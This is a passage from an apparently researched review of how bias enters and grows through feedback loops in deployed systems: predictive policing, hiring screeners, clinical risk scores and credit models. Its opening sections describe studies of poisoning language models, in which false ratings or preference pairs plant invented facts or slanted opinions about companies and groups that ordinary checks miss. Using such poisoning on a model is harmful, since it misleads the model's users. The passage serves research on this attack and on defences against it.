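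In the main experiment, an attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings to try to make the model treat an invented animal as real. A model with 7 billion parameters chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards. The figure after training was 65% if the attacker had added the question itself to each request. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%.

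Adding honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. In a version with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings concerned other subjects and so did not counteract the false ones. Honest ratings on the same subject might have worked better, but the team did not test this.

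The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 ratings, of which as many as 40% were false, the model went back to what it had known before. Even with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the planted claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of the model's code. Hillel and colleagues say this is because the attack only had to favour something the model already knew how to do. That fits the stereotype experiments, in which it was easier to strengthen an existing leaning than to create one.

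The main results come from a training method that learns from single ratings. The attack was much less effective with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers. The false description then appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a model's response to corrupted preferences is harder to predict than its response to corrupted numerical scores.

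### Poisoned preference data

Developers often save money by using public collections of preferences, in which people have marked the better of two answers. They use these to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added false pairs to two such collections. The pairs favored answers that mentioned a chosen subject in a chosen tone, either positive or negative. The six subjects included Coca-Cola, Shell and refugees.

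One collection contained votes on Reddit, and the other contained ratings of a chatbot's helpfulness. The false pairs made up 1% of the first and about 5% of the second. The table shows how often the reward model chose a planted answer over the one people had preferred, and how often it agreed with people on ordinary pairs.

| Collection | Chose the planted answer: clean data | Chose the planted answer: poisoned data | Agreed with people: clean data | Agreed with people: poisoned data |
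|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 65% | 90% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Chatbot ratings | 22% | 88% | 71.8% | 71.8% |

This is the clearest example of a bias that ordinary checks miss, because the reward model did just as well as before on normal test data. The planted answers also closely resembled the real ones, and Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that looking for suspicious examples is not an effective defence. A developer could instead test the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in their attitude to a particular company or group, but would need some idea of which companies or groups to check.

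### What a loop does to false records

In the urn model of policing, patrols follow past crime records, and new records come only from the areas they visit. Suppose areas A and B have the same crime rate and five records each, and someone adds five false records for A.

With the five false records added, Area A has 10 of the 15 records. Its expected long-run share of patrols rises from 50% to 67%, and its chance of ending up with more than half rises from 50% to 91%. If each area had started with 500 records, the same five false ones would raise the expected share to only 50.2% and the chance to about 56%. An attacker therefore gains most by acting early, while the system has little data.

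The loop amplifies the attack in the number of misleading records but not in percentage terms, since A's expected share stays at 67%. After 1,000 new records, the expected totals are 677 for A and 338 for B, so A's false lead has grown from five to 339. The new records are genuine reports of real crimes, which makes the distortion hard to find by looking for fakes. If the officer had chosen the area by tossing a coin, A's expected lead would still be five, and its share of the records would be back to 50.2%.

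Most systems get some data that do not depend on their own decisions. Let ρ be the fraction of new records that come from patrols, and suppose that the rest come from residents, who report equally often in both areas. If A's share is a distance *a* above 50%, a new record will on average raise A's surplus by ρ*a*. As the total number of records N grows, *a* then changes roughly in proportion to

N^(ρ − 1).

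The next table shows A's expected share of the records once the total has grown from 15 to 1,500.

| New records that come from patrols | A's expected share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.2% |
| 50% | 51.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% |
| 100% | 66.7% |

With a partial loop, an injected bias therefore fades, but more slowly than it would without a loop. The best defence in this model is a steady supply of independent data. Ensign and colleagues' discount for crimes in heavily patrolled areas also works, because the false records then gradually lose their weight. Deleting the false records late does not work, because by then most of A's surplus consists of real records that the system collected because of the false ones.

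If the true crime rates differ, the feedback loop concentrates more and more on the area with more crime even without false records, which only speed this up or delay it.

### An attack and a loop together

The percentage itself grows only if the system exaggerates what it learns, which a poisoned reward model can do. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained such a reward model and then ran three rounds of a loop. In each round, a language model wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model then trained on the picked answers.

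Picking one answer out of 32 can quickly enlarge a small bias. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers praise a certain company and that the reward model always ranks such an answer first. The chance that at least one of the 32 answers praises the company is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. About 28% of the next round's training data would therefore praise the company, compared with 1% of the model's ordinary answers.

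The measured growth was slower, as expected when the reward model does not always choose the planted answer. In most experiments, one round was enough to double the share of answers with the planted opinion, and the share generally kept rising with further rounds. Repeated rounds therefore amplified the injected bias, which is consistent with Roe and colleagues' results with repeated preference training.

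In the main set-up, the same poisoned data was used to train both the reward model and the first version of the language model. Using separate data for the two made the attack less effective. A likely reason is that a language model trained on clean data rarely writes the planted opinion, so the reward model has few examples of it to select.

The experiment is a hard test because no new human preferences arrived between rounds, so nothing in the loop could correct the bias. None of the other experiments described here ran a loop for more than one round. Hillel and colleagues trained a model on ratings of its own answers, but only once. These experiments show that someone can plant a bias, but not what happens to it in a system that keeps learning. A more realistic experiment would let honest users keep rating the model after the attack, vary how often they do so, and measure how quickly the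 planted opinion fades or grows.

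## Field studies of predictive policing

Predictive policing is the standard example of a runaway loop, but the example comes from simulations and proofs, such as the one about the urn. For the loop to run in a real city, police have to follow the software's forecasts, their presence has to add to the crime records of the places they visit, and the added records have to raise later forecasts. Researchers have studied whether police follow the forecasts and what happens to crime and arrests when they do. None of the studies below traced how a change in the records affected later forecasts.

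### The Oakland simulation

The best-known warning comes from Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* They used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of such software. It divides a city into small squares and calculates for each one

expected crime = μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, θ is the expected number of further crimes that each crime leads to, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. If ω is 0.1, half of the effect has gone after a week. Police then give extra attention to the squares with the highest expected crime. The formula contains nothing about the residents, and it does not distinguish a burglary that a victim reported from a drug arrest that an officer chose to make.

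Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, using drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug use took place by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

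This part of the study shows that the forecasts were biased relative to drug use. It does not show that they amplified bias, because Lum and Isaac did not compare the disparity in the forecasts with the disparity already in the arrest records.

They then added a feedback loop: whenever the algorithm targeted a square, they increased the crimes recorded there that day by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in expected crime between targeted and other squares grew larger than in a run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an unmeasured assumption about how officers behave. It also limits the loop's effect, because a square's records can never exceed the original figure by more than 20%, and squares without extra patrols keep all of their records. In the urn model, by contrast, an unvisited area produces no new records.

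Critics questioned the drug-use estimates, which place users at their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both researchers worked, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the loop doesn't depend on these estimates, since extra discoveries in targeted places would distort even a representative set of records. That is correct, but the loop still requires police to make the extra discoveries. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police turned predictive policing down, so the city could not provide a test.

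### The Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial in Los Angeles used PredPol's algorithm in actual patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

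Across the divisions taken together, Brantingham and colleagues detected no difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70, so chance alone would often produce differences this large). In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests did not rise on algorithm days.

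Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. The table covers arrests of Black, Latino and white people. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted because the algorithm was used on fewer days there.

| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst | Arrests in boxes: algorithm | Black share: analyst | Black share: algorithm | Arrests per 100 crimes: analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
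| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm picked boxes with much more crime than the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime stayed level or fell. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise, so the algorithm seems to have shifted arrests into its boxes rather than increased the total. Its boxes accounted for only about 6% of all arrests in the three divisions, compared with 3% for the boxes on analyst days.

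The ethnic make-up of arrests in the boxes did not differ detectably either (p = 0.40), but there were too few arrests to rule out a difference. In Southwest, the change in the Black share could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The trial would have needed about 1,250 arrests in boxes under each method to detect a five-point rise reliably.

The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. The algorithm and the analyst took turns in the same division, and any crimes that officers recorded on algorithm days entered the history that both used later, so a loop would have shifted both sets of maps. Detecting it would have required separate areas with separate records, or a measure of how the boxes changed over the months.

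The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who can have biases of their own, so an algorithm that does no worse than they do may still be biased. It also compared arrests, which leave out stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they warn that the outcome might be worse if the software learned from arrests or from offences that police can choose whether to pursue. Brantingham and Mohler also had a stake in the result, as they co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, according to a footnote in the journal version.

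Isaac (2018), one of the Oakland researchers, re-analysed the trial in *Human in the Loop* and came to the opposite conclusion. Isaac converted the arrests in the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents of each group and found a significant increase for Black people. The conversion creates much of that significance. A division has the same residents on both kinds of day, so population cannot explain a difference between the two. In Foothill, where Black people are 3.4% of residents, the conversion turns 2 and 9 arrests into far larger numbers, which the test treats as real counts.

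Isaac also compared arrest rates before and after Foothill began using PredPol. In the division's highest-crime neighbourhoods, the rate rose by 47.5% for Black residents and 48.4% for white residents. There was no comparison with similar divisions that did not use the software, so the rise can't be attributed to PredPol. A stronger criticism is that the trial counted arrests of every kind. In Foothill, over 41% of arrests were for minor offences such as loitering or drug possession, and under 11% were for property crimes, so most of the arrests in the analysis had little to do with what the software predicted.

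### Patrols that raise some records and lower others

Jabri's working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) came closer to observing a loop. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police received 24 PredPol boxes per district for each day shift. In November 2019 the department added home and business burglaries to the crimes the software used, which changed the list of boxes. The software kept calculating a list from the original crimes, but officers no longer saw it.

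Jabri compared boxes on the old list while police were receiving it with boxes on the same list after they stopped receiving it. She adjusted for each box's past crime and for conditions in each district at the time. The table shows the estimated effect of sending a box to the police, per 1,000 boxes in a single shift.

| Type of record | Change | Average in predicted boxes | Did the software use it? |
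|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 | No |

Serious crime fell by nearly 30%, and it did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. A second method, which compared boxes just above and just below the software's cut-off, gave a larger fall of 5.0. The result for traffic incidents is significant only at the 10% level. The increase in calls about shots fired is statistically clearer, but its exact size is doubtful because it is larger than the average for the predicted boxes.

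Whether the loop concentrates patrols or spreads them out therefore depends on which records the software learns from. When patrols deter burglary and robbery, the places they visit produce fewer records, and later forecasts should send police elsewhere. The urn model leaves out this self-correction. Calls about shots fired increase with patrols, because officers hear shots themselves and residents may be more willing to report them with police nearby. If the software gave every record equal weight, the fall in serious crime would have outweighed the extra calls by about 2.3 records per 1,000 boxes, and the loop in this jurisdiction would, on balance, have spread patrols out.

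That balance could reverse if a department gave the system data on traffic offences or drug arrests, which officers mostly discover themselves. Lum and Isaac's assumption that recorded crime rises by 20% may suit offences of that kind, but the serious crimes in Jabri's data fell. She did not measure whether the forecasts changed in response.

Her results on race are more worrying than those from Los Angeles. In boxes that police received, arrests for serious violent crime fell by 82% for white people but only 8% for Black people. When the surrounding boxes are included, white arrests fell by 68% and Black arrests rose by 24%, although the rise on its own could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was significant in the wider area (p = 0.02) and borderline in the boxes alone (p = 0.09). Black people were also disproportionately likely to be arrested in traffic incidents (p =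 0.05). For serious property crime, arrests fell by an estimated 100% for white people and 70% for Black people, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

These disparities could grow without a feedback loop, because officers treat people differently in the places where the software sends them. If the software doesn't learn from arrests, arrests can't directly affect its later forecasts. The estimates also rest on rare events, with about one expected arrest of a Black person for serious violence per 1,000 boxes. The department kept no record of where its patrols went, so Jabri could measure only the effect of giving officers the boxes, not the effect of officers visiting them.

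### Violent crime in Pittsburgh

In a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh, researchers tried to limit feedback loops by forecasting only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*). People tend to report these crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so patrols should have little effect on how many are recorded.

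The team divided each of the city's six police zones into two halves. Each week, only one half of each zone received extra patrols at its predicted hot spots, and the halves swapped the following week. At any time the extra patrols covered 0.5% of the city. Half of the hot spots were "chronic", the places with the most violence over the past year. The rest were "temporary", places where a small neural network predicted that violence would rise above its usual level.

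Hot spots in the treated halves had about 71 serious violent crimes over the year, 25% fewer than the 95 in the untreated halves. The number of victims who were Black or from other non-white groups fell by 40%. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each one.

Extra patrols therefore reduced the records that the software learned from, as they did for serious crime in Jabri's study. They also added almost no arrests that could have fed a loop. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the low number of arrests to a police policy of talking to residents and avoiding strict enforcement of minor offences. The researchers did not measure stops or searches, and a department with more aggressive tactics could get a different result from the same forecasts.

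The choice of forecasting method also affected how widely police spread their patrols. Over the year, the chronic hot spots covered 1.8% of the city and the temporary ones 9.0%, although there were equal numbers of each every week. A forecast based on a long-run average keeps selecting the same places by design, even without a feedback loop.

### Forecasts that police may not have followed

Reporters from Gizmodo found the largest set of real forecasts, millions of them, which PredPol had left in unprotected online storage. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, analysed 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 police departments between 2018 and early 2021.

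In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of white residents. The pattern was widespread but weak, with a median correlation of −0.26 between forecasts and the white share of a neighbourhood's population (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Some places received a very large number of forecasts. The software predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days at one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol blamed the repeat forecasts on the department, which it said had created too many shifts.

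The Markup measured these disparities against the resident population. PredPol's chief executive replied that the software sent more patrols to places where residents reported more crime. If so, the forecasts could be disproportionate to population while accurately reflecting the reports. The Markup's journalists couldn't determine whether this was the case, because they couldn't check the forecasts against the crimes that followed. PredPol advised departments not to forecast drug offences, but some did anyway, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 such forecasts.

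The company had reason to expect a disparity. In 2018 a team led by one of its founders estimated that PredPol would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, arguing that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

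It is much less clear whether the forecasts changed what police did. The Markup obtained arrest data from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. The most-targeted neighbourhoods had more arrests per head than elsewhere, but police had already been making arrests there.

Some officers apparently ignored the forecasts. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to fewer than 2% of them, although the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. A feedback loop is unlikely to start if officers do not act on the forecasts. The disparity in the forecasts is well documented, but there is little evidence that it fed back into the data in these cities.

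### Where these tools stand now

Los Angeles dropped PredPol, the main product behind this debate, in 2020. That year Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and its clients have since moved to SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter. In a 2026 review, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, concludes that stand-alone predictive policing has largely receded while forecasting has become part of broader police software.

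Doubts about effectiveness, as well as concern about bias, contributed to the decline of predictive policing. The inspector general in Los Angeles found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and a randomised trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. According to the R Street Institute, a 2024 review screened 161 studies of forecasts of where crime will occur and found only six that met its highest standard of evidence.

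Some newer tools forecast risk from features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Extra patrols don't change where the bus stops are, so using such features should weaken a feedback loop. It would not remove the loop entirely, because developers still need crime records to work out how much each feature matters.

Other systems score people instead of places. Chicago's "heat list", which the city ended in 2019, used arrest data to estimate who would be involved in violence. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. If those arrests then raised their scores, the list would have created a feedback loop, but the evaluation, as the R Street Institute describes it, did not establish this. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that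 forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. That description does not cover software such as PredPol, which forecasts places.

Governments are still pursuing predictive policing. In September 2026, Techdirt reported on a 404 Media investigation that found that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the units learn from the results of those stops, they will have results only for the drivers they selected. In Britain, the civil-liberties group Liberty is campaigning for independent tests of police AI, including predictive tools, before police use it. The Home Affairs Committee (2026) opened a parliamentary inquiry into police technology on 25 November.

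### Four questions about policing, and the data to answer them

Predictive policing forecasts are uneven relative to population, and the Oakland forecasts were also uneven relative to estimated drug use, but neither comparison shows that the software amplified the bias in its data. To test that, researchers could compare each neighbourhood's share of the forecasts with its share of the crime records given to the software. They could then estimate how skewed the records were by surveying residents about crimes they had suffered, including unreported ones. The survey would have to be large, because national surveys provide little information about individual neighbourhoods.

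The field studies do not show whether the gap grows over rounds, but the forecasts that The Markup collected cover up to three years in some cities. A researcher could calculate the share of each month's forecasts that went to the neighbourhoods that had received the most at the start. If that share did not grow, it would be evidence against a strong runaway loop, at least over that period. An increase would need further investigation, because crime itself might have become more concentrated.

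A department could test whether the feedback loop widened the gap by running the same software once on all its records and once on only the crimes that residents reported. If police follow the forecasts based on all records and the two sets of forecasts increasingly differ, the crimes that officers discover are a likely cause. The test is imperfect because patrols can also affect what residents report, as the calls about shots fired suggest. A stronger test would randomly assign some districts to follow the forecasts for a year or more and others not to, and would keep their data separate. GPS tracking of patrol cars would show whether officers followed the forecasts.

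None of these studies examined false records, so they don't show whether the loop would amplify deliberate interference. Such interference is plausible because police departments have an interest in what their statistics show. Isaac cites a criminologist who observed in 1941 that police departments tended to report facts that reflected well on their administration. An auditor could look for false records by checking a sample against the original emergency calls. PredPol's suggested settings use only the past 365 days of crime, so a false record would drop out after a year, and any distortion that lasted longer would have to come from the loop.

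## Field studies of hiring, health care and lending

Large audits have found disparities in real hiring, health care and lending systems. None of the studies below measured whether a disparity grew as a deployed system retrained, although a feedback loop could plausibly start in all three fields.

### Screening job applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, whose software screens applicants for other employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants whose results resemble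 the employees'. On average it rejects 42% of applications, and the researchers assume that employers rarely reconsider them.

They applied the same US 80% rule of thumb as Solans and colleagues, comparing each group's recommendation rate with that of the most successful group. With all positions pooled, every group passed. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported a similarly reassuring result. But under US guidelines the rule applies to each job separately, and when positions are pooled, one that favours a group can cancel out one that disfavours it.

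| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the rule for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These disparities arose even though the games contain no names or hobbies and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. The figures cover only the 40% or so of applicants who stated their race. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers, the researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias". Their data can't show an increase because they don't include how the same employers chose applicants before using the software.

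Bommasani and colleagues also found that the same people were repeatedly rejected. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can count against an applicant at several companies. In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and the share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so some of the repeated rejections may have been justified.

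The training method could create a feedback loop. If an employer hires people the model recommended and later uses them as the "current employees" to train the next model, the old model's choices shape the new one's training data. Any group the old model disfavoured would supply fewer examples. The study did not follow models from one version to the next, so it is unknown whether this happened at pymetrics.

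### Models that prefer their own résumés

A newer kind of bias arises when applicants use a language model to write their applications and employers use one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 real résumés written before such models were common. The researchers had several models write a new version of each résumé's opening summary, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

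The bias score is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other. The larger models scored between 67 and 82 points after adjustment for features of the writing such as length and tone. GPT-4o scored 82, which means it would choose its own version about 91% of the time. The three models compared with human judges also chose their own versions in cases where the judges preferred the original.

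However, much of the bias against human writers could be a preference for AI-written prose in general, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with no real employers involved. Each time, a model selected four of ten résumés, which comprised two versions for each of five candidates. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

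Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text lowered its bias from 82 to 61 points. Letting it vote with two small models that had little or no bias of this kind lowered it to 30. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias, so part of this improvement may be noise, which would also make the screening less accurate.

Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring could cause "lock-in", with the favoured style spreading among applicants and strengthening its own advantage. They did not test this, and the spread could also remove the advantage, since nobody would gain if every applicant used the same tool. People who could not or would not switch would be harmed, and the harm would last if employers trained later screening models on the résumés of shortlisted applicants. The closest test of a hiring loop is still the laboratory game with invented villages.

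### Health care: the wrong target

In the best-known case of bias in a health algorithm, a widely used American program selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses by predicting how much their care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the program in 2019. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the disparity in real patient records, but the 46.5% is a calculation of what a corrected program would have done.

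The program could have caused this harm without exaggerating anything, since even perfect predictions of cost could be biased when measured against need. Using the program could have made the bias worse if patients in the scheme saw more doctors, ran up higher costs and so kept their high scores. It could also have reduced the bias if the extra help kept them out of hospital and lowered their costs. The 2019 study examined the program's scores but not successive versions of the program, so it can't show whether either effect occurred.

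In June 2026 Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then on the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* KFF, a health-policy organisation, credits the research with influencing hospital practice worldwide. According to KFF, the episode's main point is that the context of the data determines whether an AI tool is useful and fair, which is much the same lesson as in 2019. KFF gives no figures for how common such errors are today.

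### Forecasts that change the patient

Doctors use clinical predictions to prevent the predicted outcome, which creates a feedback problem that most of the earlier examples lack. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and medication, the blood pressure holds, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

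Retraining can turn this apparent error into a real one. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with certain warning signs would develop low blood pressure without treatment, and that early treatment prevents 30 of these cases. The records then show only 10 cases. A model retrained on these records estimates a 10% risk for patients with the same signs, doctors stop intervening, and 40 of the next 100 such patients develop low blood pressure. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals".

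If doctors withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly, the lack of treatment may itself cause the bad outcome and make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) works out mathematically when a model can harm patients and still stay accurate. It also finds that a drop in a model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping. The analysis covers a single deployment without retraining.

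Either effect could create a bias between groups if doctors respond to warnings unequally. For example, if they acted faster on warnings about men than on warnings about women, men with warning signs would look safer in the records than they are. A retrained model could then warn about these men too rarely, and the loop would harm the group that had received better care.

All of this work is theoretical and uses invented patients. The closest real case is SPARRA, a score that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Its third version ran from 2013 to 2023 without an update. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built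 the fourth version from 4.8 million residents' records from 2013 to 2018.

Doctors could already see and act on version 3's scores in those years. If they prevented some admissions, version 4 learned from records in which high-risk patients looked healthier than they would have without help. Liley and colleagues found that version 4 predicts better, since the 50,000 people it rated most at risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the 50,000 chosen by version 3. That improvement does not show whether a loop affected the scores. Researchers could test this only if they knew which doctors had acted on version 3's scores and compared their patients with similar patients whose doctors had not.

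### Borrowers a lender never sees

An employer learns only about the people it hires, and a lender similarly never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's next credit model is therefore trained only on people the previous model approved. Welfare agencies that investigate only claimants with high fraud scores have a similar gap in their data.

A bank sees defaults only among the people it lends to, so some of its mistakes last longer than others. Suppose it refuses any group with an estimated default rate above 10%. If it estimates 8% for a group whose true rate is 12%, it lends to members of that group, sees the defaults and corrects the estimate. If it estimates 12% for a group whose true rate is 8%, it lends them nothing and never discovers the error. Retraining can therefore leave an overestimate of a group's risk in place, even though it corrects underestimates. The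 overestimate need not grow, and in this example it stays at 12%.

A lender can fill the gap directly by lending to some people whom its model would reject, as the German online lender Kreditech did. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 small loans that the company granted without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted in the normal way. The company normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the same share of the sample would have been accepted, those it would have rejected defaulted roughly three times as often as the rest. The model therefore correctly rated them as riskier on average, though it may still have been wrong about some groups among them.

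In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) also used randomly approved loans to test ways of correcting for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Adding guesses about how these applicants would have repaid to the training data improved predictions only modestly. A better method of judging a model's accuracy was more useful, and they estimate that using it to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profits by about 8%. They also simulated a loop of 500 retraining rounds. They studied accuracy and profit, not whether missing outcomes widen gaps between men and women or between ethnic groups.

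In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared returns across groups of borrowers on 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They reasoned that loans to every group should be about equally profitable if the platform priced risk correctly. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers got relatively favourable prices.

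The team traced these gaps partly to errors in estimating risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the team built a substitute from the same information. The substitute overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Adding gender and race to the model would correct both errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them. The audit covers one year of approved loans and does not include any retraining.

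### A claim about feedback and gender

*How AI Fails Women*, an October 2026 report by the Gender Equity Policy Institute, an American research group, states the amplification argument in strong terms. It lists four mechanisms that it says recur wherever AI makes decisions about people. One is that biased output "becomes part of the data on which the next model trains" and so amplifies gender bias.

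The findings that the institute highlights support the existence of bias much better than they support this mechanism:

- A large online lender overestimated women's risk. The description matches the audit by Coots and colleagues.
- GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as an explanation for breathlessness when the patient was a woman, although the real cause was a blood clot in the lungs.
- Women were rearrested less often than men with the same score on two criminal-justice tools.
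- Language models asked for an "intelligent" person mostly produced men.

Each of these studies compares women and men at one point in time. None tracks a model's output into the training data of a later model, or measures how a gap changes over time.

The lending case also shows why feedback doesn't always amplify bias. Women who take out these loans repay better than the model predicts, and the lender sees this. But a retrained model that isn't allowed to use gender has trouble learning from it, so the overpricing may persist. It could grow if high prices drove away the most reliable women or pushed some borrowers into default, but someone would have to measure that. University of Bath's *AI lending will make finance deals even more unfair for women* reports a calculation that letting machine learning set sales commissions on loans would cut the benefit to women by 42% and to men by 17%.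 The researchers suggest that past bad deals for women in the data were to blame, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

Laboratory evidence supports the institute's claim better, since gender gaps grew in some of the retraining experiments. The claim is therefore plausible as a warning, but field evidence does not yet show a pattern across all the areas the institute lists.

### Why nobody has followed a system through several updates

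None of these field studies follows one deployed system over several retraining rounds. Liley and colleagues come closest, with a single update. Kozodoi and colleagues ran 500 rounds, but in a simulation.

Time is one obstacle to observing feedback loops, because a score that goes ten years without an update would take decades to go through several rounds of feedback. Studies of updating clinical models have mostly used research databases instead of working systems, so they largely miss the effect of doctors acting on the predictions.

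Companies also control the data. Bommasani and colleagues worked under non-disclosure agreements, and their access ended in December 2025. They worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data and suggest that legislators consider requiring access. Even with access, researchers often do not know who belongs to which group. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, and Coots and colleagues had to use estimates of race and gender based largely on borrowers' names. Errors in such estimates could hide a gap that widens by only a point or two per round.

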